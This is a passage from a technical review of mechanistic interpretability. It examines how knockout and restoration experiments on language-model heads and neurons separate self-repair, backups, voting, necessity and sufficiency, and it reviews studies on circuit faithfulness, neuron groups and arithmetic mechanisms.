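$D$ is the direct contribution of the removed heads. $R$ is the reduction in opposition from suppression heads, which attend to the name the model is about to predict and lower its logit. $B$ is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and neuron blocks, and $N$ is the effect of normalisation. The equation holds by definition, apart from small numerical errors.

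Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. They adjusted the knockouts so that each model lost a direct contribution of about 0.8, then tested the models on 2,000 new prompts.

| Parameters | Contribution removed ($D$) | Less suppression ($R$) | Change in other modules ($B$) | Normalisation ($N$) | Margin lost ($H$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
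| 410 million | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

In the three smaller models, the knockout slightly raised the margin. A researcher who looked only at the output would have concluded that the retrieval heads were useless or mildly harmful. Of the two smallest models, the 410-million-parameter one recovered mostly through reduced suppression, while the 1-billion-parameter one recovered entirely through other modules. Similar damage curves can thus come from different mechanisms, even in models of the same family.

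The three larger models lost more than half of the removed contribution. One reason is that their suppression heads normally subtract less from the margin, so less can be regained when a knockout reduces that subtraction. These heads subtract an amount equal to about 25% of the margin in the 410-million-parameter model and about 5% in the 12-billion-parameter model. The comparison includes only one trained network of each size, so some of the differences may not be due to size.

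The split describes what happened after the knockout, but it can be a poor guide to what would happen if one of the responses were missing. In the 1-billion model, a single head supplied at least 90% of the positive response from other heads. When Gupta and colleagues held this head at its intact output, the margin fell by only 0.10. When they also held the suppression heads at their intact outputs, it fell by 0.82, about as much as the knockout had removed. The suppression heads had contributed nothing to the original recovery, but apparently compensated once the main backup could not respond. Compensation can therefore mislead studies of recovery in the same way that it makes single knockouts unreliable.

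The 12-billion-parameter model shows a different limitation of the split. The net response from other heads was only 0.07, but preventing the 34 most helpful heads from responding increased the loss by 0.30. Gupta and colleagues suggest that helpful and harmful responses partly cancelled, but they have not tested this.

### Spare voters and silent opponents

Self-repair can make strong votes look weak. Knocking out the three name movers in GPT-2 small one at a time causes damages that add up to 0.30, and knocking them out together causes damage of 0.28. Because the two figures are so close, the name movers look like three weak voters that interact little and whose scores add. Yet together they write 2.52 of support for the right name, about nine times the joint damage.

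We would also expect no interaction if later modules respond in proportion to the missing support. Suppose three voters each add 1 to the margin and a counterweight subtracts half of their total. The margin is 1.5 in the intact network, 1.0 after one removal and 0.5 after two. Each removal lowers the margin by 0.5, so the effects add up exactly, but every vote appears to be half its true size. A test for interaction among the voters would not reveal the counterweight.

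A researcher can measure the votes themselves by holding the later modules at the outputs they had before the knockout. Releasing these modules one group at a time then shows which groups compensate, although the experiments on the 1-billion model show that the order of release may matter.

The source of the recovery also affects what we can infer from a harmless knockout about the remaining evidence. If a spare voter compensates for the loss, the network has further support for the answer. But voters must compute their contributions separately, so if the spare's contribution depends on whether another module is present, it is better described as a backup. If an opponent stops contributing instead, the answer survives because there is less evidence against it, and the network has gained no new support.

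When a knockout makes suppression heads stop subtracting from the margin, the network can recover only as much as they subtracted before. In GPT-2 XL, these heads normally subtract 0.41. Gupta and colleagues found that removing the ten strongest retrieval heads eliminated 0.32 of that subtraction, so later removals can eliminate little more. Extrapolating from the first few knockouts would therefore overestimate how well the network tolerates further damage.

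Removing the compensating module as well can help to identify its role. With the main module gone, removing a spare voter does further damage, while removing a silent opponent does nothing. However, an opponent may also start voting the other way. Ahmad and colleagues found a neuron in Gemma-2-9B that subtracted 2.1 from the combined margin for true and false statements in the intact model but added 3.9 at the most extreme dose. Testing it only after the intervention would make it look like a spare voter, so the test must also measure the module's contribution in the intact network.

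## How are necessity and sufficiency told apart?

Removing a module from a working network tests whether the module is necessary, and keeping it while removing the others tests whether it is sufficient. If removing a module does no harm, the module is unnecessary, but it may still be able to produce the answer by itself. A module that takes part in a vote is often neither necessary nor sufficient, so a researcher looking for votes has to test sets of modules as well as single ones.

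### Removing, keeping and restoring

Necessity and sufficiency are relative to a behaviour, a set of inputs, a replacement value and the other modules that are still running. Let $N$ be the set of modules under test. Let $v(S)$ be 1 if the network shows the behaviour with only the modules in $S$ intact, and 0 if it does not. Then a module $m$ is

- necessary if $v(N) = 1$ and $v(N \setminus \{m\}) = 0$,
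- sufficient if $v(\{m\}) = 1$ and $v(\varnothing) = 0$.

Both definitions compare the network with $m$ to the network without it, but the test of necessity runs all the other modules and the test of sufficiency runs none of them. The same definitions apply to a set of modules removed or kept together.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined both as probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that an effect would have been absent without its cause, given that both occurred. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that the cause would have produced the effect, given that neither occurred. For a network, a researcher can calculate both by counting. Suppose an intact classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 images, and removing a module makes it wrong on 50 of those. The probability of necessity is 50/900, or about 6%. The damaged network also misclassifies 90 of the 100 images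 that the intact one got wrong, so it is wrong on 140 in total. Putting the module back corrects 50 of them, so the probability of sufficiency is 50/140, or about 36%. This is a weaker kind of sufficiency than the one defined above, because the other modules keep running throughout.

A third experiment restores a module's normal output instead of keeping only that module. The researcher runs the network on an altered input with a different answer (a corrupted run) and inserts the module's output from the normal run. Heimersheim and Nanda treat this as a test of sufficiency, but it can give a different result from keeping the module alone. In their invented example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the score for "Prize". The model fails if a researcher keeps only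 the neuron, because the neuron never receives "Nobel", but it succeeds if the researcher restores the neuron's normal output in a corrupted run, because the head had already copied "Nobel" when that output was recorded. Restoring one late module can therefore reproduce the effect of a whole chain, so this test finds only a cross-section of the mechanism.

As Oskin's experiments showed, tests that keep a few modules and replace the rest are especially sensitive to the replacement values. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied how language models learn arbitrary labels from examples, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. In Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao kept the heads they had identified and replaced the output of every other head at the position where the model answers. When the replacements were average values from ordinary text, the margin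 fell from 1.13 to −0.79. Keeping a random set of heads gave −0.83 and keeping none gave −0.82, so the test could not distinguish a good set from a useless one. When the replacements came from matching prompts, keeping 79 identified heads preserved 0.67 of a margin of 1.14, while keeping a random set of about the same size preserved 0.16.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured this sensitivity in small image classifiers. They searched for circuits, meaning sets of parts that reproduce the network's behaviour when the other parts are replaced, in this case with zero or average values. They then checked whether the circuits still matched the network for every replacement value that a continuous range of inputs could produce. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits passed, depending on the classifier and on whether the search had used zero or average values.

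### How many modules are enough?

Suppose $n$ modules all favour the right answer on some input, and the network gives that answer only if at least $q$ are intact. The smallest sufficient set has $q$ members. Removing $n-q$ modules still leaves enough, so the smallest blocking set has $n-q+1$ members. The table gives the sizes for five modules.

| Modules needed ($q$) | Mechanism | Smallest sufficient set | Smallest blocking set | Is each module necessary? | Is each module sufficient? |
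|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Backups | 1 | 5 | No | Yes |
| 3 | Majority vote | 3 | 3 | No | No |
| 5 | Chain | 5 | 1 | Yes | No |

In the majority vote among five modules, any three are enough, and removing any three leaves only two, which is too few. Each of the ten possible trios is therefore both sufficient and blocking, but no single module is either.

A researcher needs the sizes of both the smallest sufficient set and the smallest blocking set, because the number of modules involved is usually unknown. If the smallest sufficient set has three members, the mechanism could be a chain of three modules, a majority vote among five, or a rule that requires any three out of ten. The smallest blocking set would have one member in the first case, three in the second and eight in the third. The two sizes add up to $n+1$, where $n$ is the number of modules, so a researcher can calculate $n$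 from them.

However, $q$ depends on the rest of the network as well as on the modules. Suppose each of five modules adds 1 to the margin. If everything else subtracts 0.5, one module is enough and the five look like backups. If everything else subtracts 2.5, three are needed, and if it subtracts 4.5, all five are. $q$ also depends on what replaces a module's output. In the first case, if the replacement is the module's output on an opposite-answer input, and this subtracts 1 from the margin, three intact modules are needed instead of one. The two sizes show how many modules the answer requires, but finding out how the modules combine requires measuring the margin.

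The simple formulas also fail when contributions are unequal. In the earlier example, five modules contribute 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 against a rival with a logit of 1.5. The two largest form a blocking set and are also sufficient, since they total 1.8, whereas the formula would suggest three modules. The modules contributing 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 are also sufficient, and when only those three are active, removing any one flips the answer. A search that ended there would miss the sufficient pair. If the largest contribution were 2.0 and the rival's logit 2.5, the largest module would be necessary, because the other four total only 2.0, but it would not be sufficient on its own.

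Whatever the weights, every sufficient set must share a member with every blocking set, because otherwise removing the blocking set would leave a sufficient set intact. With five equal voters, the three voters outside any pair form a blocking set, so no pair can be sufficient. Hadad and colleagues prove that the smallest set containing a member of every blocking set is a smallest sufficient set, and vice versa. They used this relation to calculate a lower limit on circuit size from blocking sets of up to three members, without testing every possible circuit.

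The proof assumes that adding modules to a sufficient set never destroys the behaviour, and counterweights violate this. Suppose modules A and B each add 2 to the margin and C subtracts 3. The intact margin is 1. Removing A lowers it to −1, so A is necessary. But B alone gives a margin of 2, so B is sufficient without A. Both results are correct because C is running in the first test but not in the second.

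Removing modules one at a time can also fail to find the smallest sufficient set. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs 1 if an odd number of its modules output 1. One module outputs the right answer, and two others output identical irrelevant signals, which cancel. Removing just one of the irrelevant modules breaks the network because the other's signal is no longer cancelled, so all three modules look necessary, even though the network still works with both irrelevant modules removed.

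### Voters as causes

Philosophers have long discussed causes that are neither necessary nor sufficient. In 1965 J. L. Mackie proposed that a cause is often an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. For example, a short circuit can't burn down a house without oxygen and something flammable. All three together are enough, but the other two would not have been enough without the short circuit. The fire could also have started another way, so this combination was not necessary.

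A member of a five-way majority vote fits this description. It is insufficient alone but a necessary part of a sufficient trio, and that trio is unnecessary because other trios would also suffice. A perfect backup does not fit because it is sufficient by itself, and a member of a chain does not fit because the full chain is necessary. When the modules are equal, Mackie's condition therefore holds exactly when $1 < q < n$. It also suggests an experiment, because removing two of the five voters makes each of the remaining three necessary.

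But a module that could have caused the answer did not necessarily do so. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies two concepts from the philosophy of causation to neural networks. In overdetermination, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both hit it at once. Either rock would have broken the bottle by itself, so removing one throw at a time would suggest that neither mattered. In preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first, and Billy's would have broken it only if hers had missed. Dormant backups are preempted causes, like Billy's throw.

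In both cases one module is enough and the smallest blocking set has two members, so set sizes cannot distinguish the two. The researcher has to check whether both modules contribute in the intact network. Mueller expects a single knockout to reveal the main module in cases of preemption, but this works only if the backup makes up just part of the loss. If it made up all of the loss, knocking out either module alone would not change the output.

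Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components have the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so removing one still makes a measurable difference. But whether a result is overdetermined depends on what is measured. When an answer has more votes than it needs to win, the winner is overdetermined, even if removing any one vote changes the margin.

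Mueller also warns that necessity does not always carry over along a causal chain. Suppose a hiker sees a boulder coming, ducks and survives. The boulder was necessary for the ducking, and the ducking was necessary for survival, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Likewise, module A may be necessary for module B's output, and B for the answer, without A being necessary for the answer. A researcher who claims that several modules form a chain therefore has to test each module's effect on the final output.

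### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Testing in both directions can separate some of these mechanisms. Chen and colleagues, who sorted the connections in GPT-2 small into AND, OR and ADDER gates, explain the logic with a toy network. Two attention heads each send a signal of 1 to a later module, which receives a total of $x$. The AND gate outputs $\max(0, x-1)$ and the OR gate outputs $1-\max(0, 1-x)$. For the ADDER gate, one signal is 1.5 instead of 1, and the module outputs $x$.

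| Gate | Both signals | One signal | Neither | Effect of corrupting one in a normal run | Effect of restoring one in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | Change | None |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | None | Change |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 | Change | Change |

Corrupting one input of an OR gate has no effect because the other input still carries the normal signal, and restoring one input of an AND gate has no effect because the other is still corrupted. Because each test misses one kind of gate, Chen and colleagues labelled connections by comparing the lists of important connections from both tests.

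Testing modules one at a time for necessity and sufficiency can miss a vote with a threshold. If three modules agree and two are needed, corrupting one still leaves two working, and restoring one in a corrupted run leaves the other two corrupted. Neither test changes the output, so none of the three appears necessary or sufficient. These tests can detect a vote that adds scores, but only if the output measure registers partial losses.

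The search method also affects the labels. When corrupting connections, a method that estimates each one's effect with all the others unchanged misses both inputs of an OR gate. A greedy search makes harmless changes permanent, so it discards the first input and then keeps the second, because the gate now depends on it. When restoring connections, the same search finds both inputs. The second input is therefore on both lists and gets the label ADDER, although it belongs to an OR gate. By the same reasoning, one input of every two-input AND gate gets the wrong label.

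For three tasks, Chen and colleagues compared the proportions of AND, OR and ADDER gates in circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. The greedy method found nearly equal numbers of each. A method that estimates effects from gradients found far fewer OR connections than AND or ADDER connections, and a method that learns which connections to keep found many ADDER connections but few of the other two kinds. Chen and colleagues attribute the last result to the method's focus on individual connections, because an AND gate's effect counts for less when it is divided among its inputs.

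The lengths of the two lists also affect the proportions. Chen and colleagues compared 100 connections found by corrupting with 60 to 140 found by restoring. If the second list has only 60 connections, at least 40 of the first 100 must be labelled AND, regardless of their function. If the second list has 140, at least 40 of those must be labelled OR. Chen and colleagues found that many ADDER connections were misclassified in this way, and they recommend lists of equal length. But two lists of equal length each have the same number of connections outside their overlap, so the numbers of AND and OR connections would be equal by construction, and only the share of ADDERs would be informative.

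In the name-completion task, AND gates usually combined heads with different functions, while OR gates combined heads with the same function, as we would expect if the heads back each other up. The three name movers fed the final output through an ADDER gate, which is consistent with a vote by adding scores. ADDER gates also had the largest overall effect on the output.

### Faithfulness and completeness

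Researchers judge a proposed circuit by how well it accounts for the whole network. Kevin Wang and colleagues defined the usual criteria in their study of name completion, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Let $F(M)$ and $F(C)$ be the average margins of the full model and the circuit. The circuit is faithful if, with everything else removed, it performs about as well as the full model, so that $|F(M)-F(C)|$ is small. On their sentences, the model's margin was 3.56 and the circuit's differed by 0.46, so they describe the circuit as 87% faithful.

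A faithful circuit can still leave out much of the mechanism. If a model has two identical chains and either is enough, one chain is perfectly faithful. Wang and colleagues therefore also require completeness, meaning that the circuit and the model should stay similar when both lose the same modules. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. If $K$ is the whole of the chain in the circuit, the circuit has nothing left while the model still has its other chain, so the difference is large.

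The circuit did well in tests that removed random subsets of heads or all heads of one type. But a search for the worst subsets found differences from the model of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original margin. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers came within 0.1 of the model's margin, closer than the full circuit, but it was much less complete in the tests with random subsets and head types. Leaving out heads that push for and against the answer can improve the match while making the explanation less complete.

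Because a circuit has too many subsets to test, some researchers use a simpler measure of completeness. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) removes the whole circuit and measures how well the rest of the model performs. Chen and colleagues used the same measure and found that removing circuits built from both corrupting and restoring did more damage than removing equally large circuits built from corrupting alone.

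This version tests whether the circuit is a blocking set, which is a weaker requirement. In a five-way majority vote, any three voters can perform the task alone, and removing them makes the network fail. A circuit of three voters therefore passes both tests, even though it omits the other two. It doesn't meet the original definition, because if $K$ is one of its voters, removing $K$ leaves the circuit with two voters and it fails, while the model still has four and succeeds.

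*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) asks for evidence that restoring the circuit revives the behaviour, removing it destroys the behaviour, and a simpler replacement preserves it, together with evidence that the results hold on new examples. *MINAR* (2026) reports an unusually clear case in a network trained to find shortest paths. A circuit of 10 parameters, from a graph of 18,240 connections, had a loss of 0.0545 by itself, slightly lower than the full network's. Removing it raised the loss to about 21,871. Theory had already predicted this circuit as the optimal solution, so the search is unlikely to have found only part of a larger vote.

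### A small core in a large circuit

Removing a few connections can break a behaviour even when a large set is needed to produce it. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) found this pattern in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, which tested whether models expect a living agent or an inanimate cause. "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a person, such as an engineer, while "The bridge was flooded by the" should be followed by something like a storm. They measured the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus that of several hundred nouns for inanimate things.

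They ranked connections between modules by estimated importance and restored the top ones in a run on the "flooded" kind of sentence. Faithfulness is the share of the difference between the two sentences that restoring these connections recovers. They selected circuits with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. Separately, they removed the top 20 connections from the full model by replacing their values with those from the other sentence.

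| Model | Connections in the sufficient circuit | Faithfulness after removing the top 20 | Lowest faithfulness after removing another 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 0.014 | 0.712 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 0.031 | 0.741 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 0.056 | 0.696 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 0.015 | 0.583 |

The last column covers neighbouring groups in the ranking, down to rank 200, and 100 random sets from the same range. Knocking out any of these did far less damage than knocking out the top 20. Punzo and colleagues describe these 20 as a necessary core. Strictly, the experiment shows that the 20 form a blocking set, not that each one is necessary.

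The result does not fit a vote among equal connections. If every connection added the same amount, a circuit would need 85% of them to reach a faithfulness of 0.85, and getting faithfulness below 0.1 would require removing more than 90% of them. A bottleneck is a better explanation. The two sentences differ only in the verb, and one of the highest-ranked connections runs from the input to the first block of neurons. If this connection carries the wrong verb, later modules can compute the wrong answer even when they are undamaged.

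The first neuron block adds little directly to the preference for people or things. Most of the direct contribution comes from later blocks, which could still vote after they receive information about the verb. The small core is therefore evidence about how this information reaches the later blocks, but not about how they combine it.

Punzo and colleagues also searched for a backup circuit. After they removed the whole sufficient circuit, the best circuit in the remaining network had a faithfulness below 0.001. But if the removal cuts off the verb, no later backup can work, so the search provides little evidence about redundancy beyond the bottleneck. The circuits were also specific to the inputs. On sentences from another dataset, where the answers were names instead of common nouns, the circuits chose correctly 5% to 52% of the time, compared with 84% to 94% for the full models.

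Gao and Gao found the opposite pattern among the "reader" heads that retrieve labels in Qwen3-4B. Removing the most important reader alone lowered the margin by only 0.09, but removing 20 readers together lowered it by 0.74. Removing random heads had almost no effect. No head in the model adds more than 0.2 directly to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 requires direct contributions from at least seven heads.

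Gao and Gao tested whether the readers were interchangeable. Doubling the output of three of them raised the margin by 0.40 on prompts with rare words as labels. Then removing the other seventeen lowered the margin by 0.89. Multiplying the three remaining outputs by four recovered only about half of the loss, and multiplying them by eight made the model worse. Gao and Gao conclude that the removed readers carried information that the three lacked. Overly strong outputs may also disrupt later modules, but if the readers were identical voters, amplifying a few should have replaced the rest.

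## Do neurons and attention heads in language models vote?

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) makes the most explicit recent claim of voting inside a language model. It identifies six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that favour words beginning with a vowel after "an", and describes how they work together as "redundant voting". The study tested all 64 combinations of the six, which allows a closer check of the claim than most knockout studies do.

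### Searching for groups of neurons

Most knockout studies start from a task and look for the modules behind it. Shilov and colleagues instead looked for neurons that repeatedly matter together on ordinary text, and worked out afterwards what each group does. They ran the model on ten million prompts, mainly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. At the last position of each prompt, they scored every neuron by

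$$a = \left|\,h\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat y)}{\partial h}\right|,$$

where $h$ is the neuron's activity and $\hat y$ is the word the model considers most likely to come next. The score estimates how much the neuron affects that prediction without requiring a knockout. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.

Shilov and colleagues then linked pairs of neurons that appeared together in these selections far more often than their separate frequencies would predict. They used a clustering algorithm to sort the linked neurons into groups, at six settings from coarse to fine, and kept groups of up to 128 neurons. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which ranked highly on more than a fifth of all prompts.

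To find out whether a group mattered on a new prompt, they chose some of the layers it spans and set neurons in those layers to zero. A group had to pass three tests in the same layers:

| Test | Neurons removed in the chosen layers | KL divergence required |
|---|---|---|
| Group necessity | The group | At least 0.7 |
| Group sufficiency | All except the group and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |
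| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |

The third test rules out cases where the prediction hardly depends on the neurons in a layer, since keeping any group of them would then preserve the prediction. A group is "sufficient" here only in a narrow sense, because every attention head and all the neurons in other layers keep working.

Shilov and colleagues counted a prompt as explained if some group passed all three tests in at least one layer. 10.3% of new prompts met this standard. The share fell to 8.7% when a single group had to pass in at least four layers together, and to 3.3% when it had to pass in at least twelve. As a baseline, they shuffled neurons between groups within each layer, which kept every group's size and layers the same. In this comparison, which used fewer prompts, the real groups explained 9.9% and the shuffled groups about 3%.

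One likely reason the shuffled groups explain anything is that a group can pass in a layer where it has only one neuron. Shuffling moves that neuron into another group, where it can pass again. So only about seven of the ten points of coverage are evidence that neurons work together. Shilov and colleagues give no baseline for the stricter counts.

### Six neurons after "an"

The six neurons are in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, one in each. When the model reads "Diagnostic services play an", it predicts "essential" with a probability of 0.75. Without the six neurons, its top prediction is "crucial". Evidently the rest of the model determines the meaning of the next word, and the six neurons rule out words that don't fit the article.

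Shilov and colleagues first tested the group on 8,000 random prompts ending in "an", whether or not the group had passed the tests on them. The intact model's first choice had an average probability of 0.57, and the last column below gives the average change in that probability.

| Neurons removed in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| The six | 4.99 | 0.42 |
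| All except four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All except the six and the always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The six layers contain 86,016 neurons, and keeping the six neurons preserved most predictions even when nearly all the others were removed. Removing six random neurons had almost no effect. Surprisingly, removing only the six did more damage than removing them along with nearly all the others. Some of the other neurons must make the prediction worse when the six are missing, either because they normally counteract the six or because they receive inputs unlike those they received in training.

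For the more detailed experiment, Shilov and colleagues used 100 prompts on which the group had passed the tests. They removed all the other neurons in the six layers, except the always-on ones, and then tried every subset of the group's six neurons. The middle column of the next table gives the average KL divergence.

| Neurons kept, by layer | Measured | If contributions simply add |
|---|---|---|
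| All six | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 | 0.06–0.07 |
| 5 and 14 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 5 and 12 | About 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 14 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| None | 4.56 | 4.57 |

The layer 14 neuron is the strongest by itself, yet removing it from the full group hardly changes the prediction. Removing the layer 5 neuron as well raises the divergence to 0.65, and removing the layer 12 neuron too raises it to 2.20. Shilov and colleagues conclude that the neurons contribute unequally and can partly substitute for one another.

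This pattern might suggest that the remaining neurons work harder when one is missing, but a plain sum would produce it too. Suppose the rest of the network puts consonant-initial words ahead by 4.5. The neuron in layer 14 adds 4.6 to the margin of vowel-initial words, the one in layer 5 adds 4.2, the one in layer 12 adds 2.2, and the other three add 2.5 between them. With all six, the margin $M$ is 9.0. If the intact model is nearly certain that a vowel comes next, losing part of that margin produces a KL divergence of about

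$$\log\left(1 + e^{-M}\right).$$

The last column of the table adds 0.06 for the damage that remains when all six are present. In this calculation, removing the neuron in layer 14 roughly halves the margin, from 9.0 to 4.4, but raises the divergence by only 0.01, because the model is almost certain of a vowel with or without the neuron.

The close match shows that these divergences are not evidence of compensation. It doesn't prove that the contributions add, because the calculation uses six numbers chosen to fit the measurements and treats an average over 100 prompts as a single prompt. A direct test would be to measure the margin between vowel-initial and consonant-initial words for the same 64 subsets. If the contributions add, each neuron should contribute the same amount to that margin whichever others are present.

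### Judging "redundant voting"

The group's neurons can stand in for each other, which is the condition for a vote, out of the four, that the group meets most clearly. The group tolerates the loss of any one neuron, and either of two different pairs can produce most of its effect.

The neuron in layer 14 lowers the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68 on its own, which is good evidence that it carries information alone. The evidence that every member of the group does so is weaker. Adding a second member to that neuron brings the divergence below 0.5 for four of the five possible partners but not for the fifth, so at least one member may contribute little.

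It is harder to establish whether the members compute their contributions separately, because they are in successive layers. The neuron in layer 14 reads a residual stream that already contains the outputs of the other five. The subset results rule out a strict chain, since this neuron works without the others and the pair in layers 5 and 12 works without it. But the layer 14 neuron might still respond more strongly when an earlier neuron has already marked the next word as vowel-initial, or more weakly, which would make it partly a backup. A researcher could test this by removing the earlier neurons and recording the layer 14 neuron's activity, or by holding that activity fixed while removing them.

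Even if the neurons don't influence one another, they may all be repeating one signal. All six are in the first half of a 32-layer model, so later layers still turn their output into a choice of word. Shilov and colleagues suggest that some of their groups may reinforce one or two shared directions across layers, providing "redundancy around a simpler computation". If the six neurons do this, they are more like copies of one signal than separate votes.

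Shilov and colleagues did not measure whether the neurons' errors are independent, and could hardly have done so with their prompts. Every prompt ends in "an", so the right answer is almost always "vowel", and the model can tell this from the last word. An error would mean that a neuron failed to respond to "an" or responded to some other word. A test of independence would have to record these errors for each neuron across many prompts, including prompts that end in other words.

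The choice of prompts also affects the result. To pass the tests, a prompt must have a divergence of at most 0.2 with all six neurons kept and at least 0.7 with none, so the first and last rows of the table partly reflect the selection. It also excludes prompts on which the six neurons barely preserve the prediction, which are the close elections where losing one vote is most likely to matter. This bias is probably small for the "an" group, because keeping the six neurons also preserved most predictions on the random sample. It could be larger for groups that pass on only a small share of the relevant prompts.

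The experiments on this group are therefore good evidence of redundancy, and they are compatible with a vote by adding scores. "Six detectors of the same word" describes the findings more accurately than "six voters".

Other groups behave differently. In one, seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 help the model copy a name from earlier in the text. After a passage about malware disguised as "Delta.exe", the intact model predicts "Delta" with near certainty, but without the group it predicts "location". Removing just one of these neurons, in layer 23, raises the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. The group cannot work without that neuron, so its members are not voting as equals. The neuron may supply information that the other six need, since it is in the group's earliest layer, or it may produce nearly all of the group's effect by itself.

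Shilov and colleagues report subset tests for only four of the thousands of groups they found. Passing their three tests shows that a group matters as a whole. Both the "an" group and the copying group pass, so these tests can't show how many of the other groups rely on redundancy and how many depend on one neuron.

### Arithmetic from many weak clues

Voting is more plausible when no single module can compute the answer. Arithmetic may be such a case, although *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes researchers as divided over whether language models calculate with an algorithm or a collection of rough rules. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that models use a collection of rules, which the paper calls a "bag of heuristics".

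When Llama-3-8B does arithmetic, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and neurons from layer 16 onwards produce the answer there. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for most of the model's performance. They matched 91% of these neurons to at least one simple rule. For example, one neuron responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range.

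Adding the scores from rules like this can pick out an exact answer. Take 226 − 68 = 158, and suppose three neurons each add 1 to the logit of every number that fits their rule. The first neuron's rule covers numbers from 150 to 180, the second's covers numbers that end in 8, and the third's covers numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 fits all three rules, so it gets the highest score, 3.

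Each of these neurons carries some evidence, and the network adds their scores, but they can't replace one another. Without the third neuron, 158 ties with 168 and 178, and without the second, it ties with nine other numbers. Losing any one neuron can therefore spoil the answer unless other rules make the same distinction.

Nikankin and colleagues tested the real neurons with two knockout experiments. In the first, they set all the neurons for one rule to zero and compared 100 problems that fit the rule with 100 that did not. Accuracy on the problems that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and it fell less on the others. The model therefore still solved about two thirds of the problems that fit the rule. Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons for this. Some neurons do not respond to problems that fit their rule, so removing them has no effect on those problems, and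 other rules still support the right answer.

In the second experiment, the researchers identified which rules applied to a single problem and removed neurons belonging to those rules. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. When they repeated the experiment on Pythia-6.9B at several stages of its training, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage.

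The two experiments show that many neurons contribute to each answer and that their contributions are specific to the problem. Because both measure accuracy, they can't show whether the contributions add together or serve as backups for each other. Nikankin and colleagues' comparison of 50 problems the model solved with 50 it got wrong is more informative on this point. The wrong answers had more relevant neurons on average, so a simple count of voters would not explain the failures. But the neurons' total contribution to the right answer's logit was slightly higher on the problems the model solved. This fits adding scores better than counting votes, though the difference was small.

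They did not measure whether the neurons err independently. Different rules should fail on different problems, which is a reason to expect some independence. But all the neurons depend on the same few heads for the numbers, so a mistake in those heads would cause errors in many neurons at once.

### What the addition neurons compute

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a more orderly system in Llama-3.1-8B. They identified 28 neurons in layer 18 (about 0.2% of the layer) whose outputs point in directions that carry the sum of two numbers. Setting these neurons to zero lowered accuracy on additions from 95% to 24%. Removing all the other neurons in layer 18 instead lowered it only to 86%.

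The same neurons help with questions about months, weekdays and hours. When asked which month is six months after August, the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 into February.

Each neuron's activity rises and falls at regular intervals as the sum increases. Feucht and colleagues sorted the neurons by the length of this interval, or period, which can be 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. The network represents a sum $n$ within period $T$ as a point on a circle, with the coordinates

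$$\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T} \quad\text{and}\quad \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}.$$

Each neuron with a given period adds an arrow in the plane of this circle, and the sum of these arrows points toward the correct position. For 18 + 4, the arrows from the period-5 neurons add up to one that points toward 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5.

One neuron's output can be ambiguous. With period 5, remainders 1 and 4 have the same cosine, 0.31, but their sines are 0.95 and −0.95. A neuron that wrote only the cosine would give the same output for both, so a second neuron that wrote the sine would be needed to tell them apart. Neurons with the same period thus contribute to one distributed representation, and each supplies part of a position rather than a complete answer.

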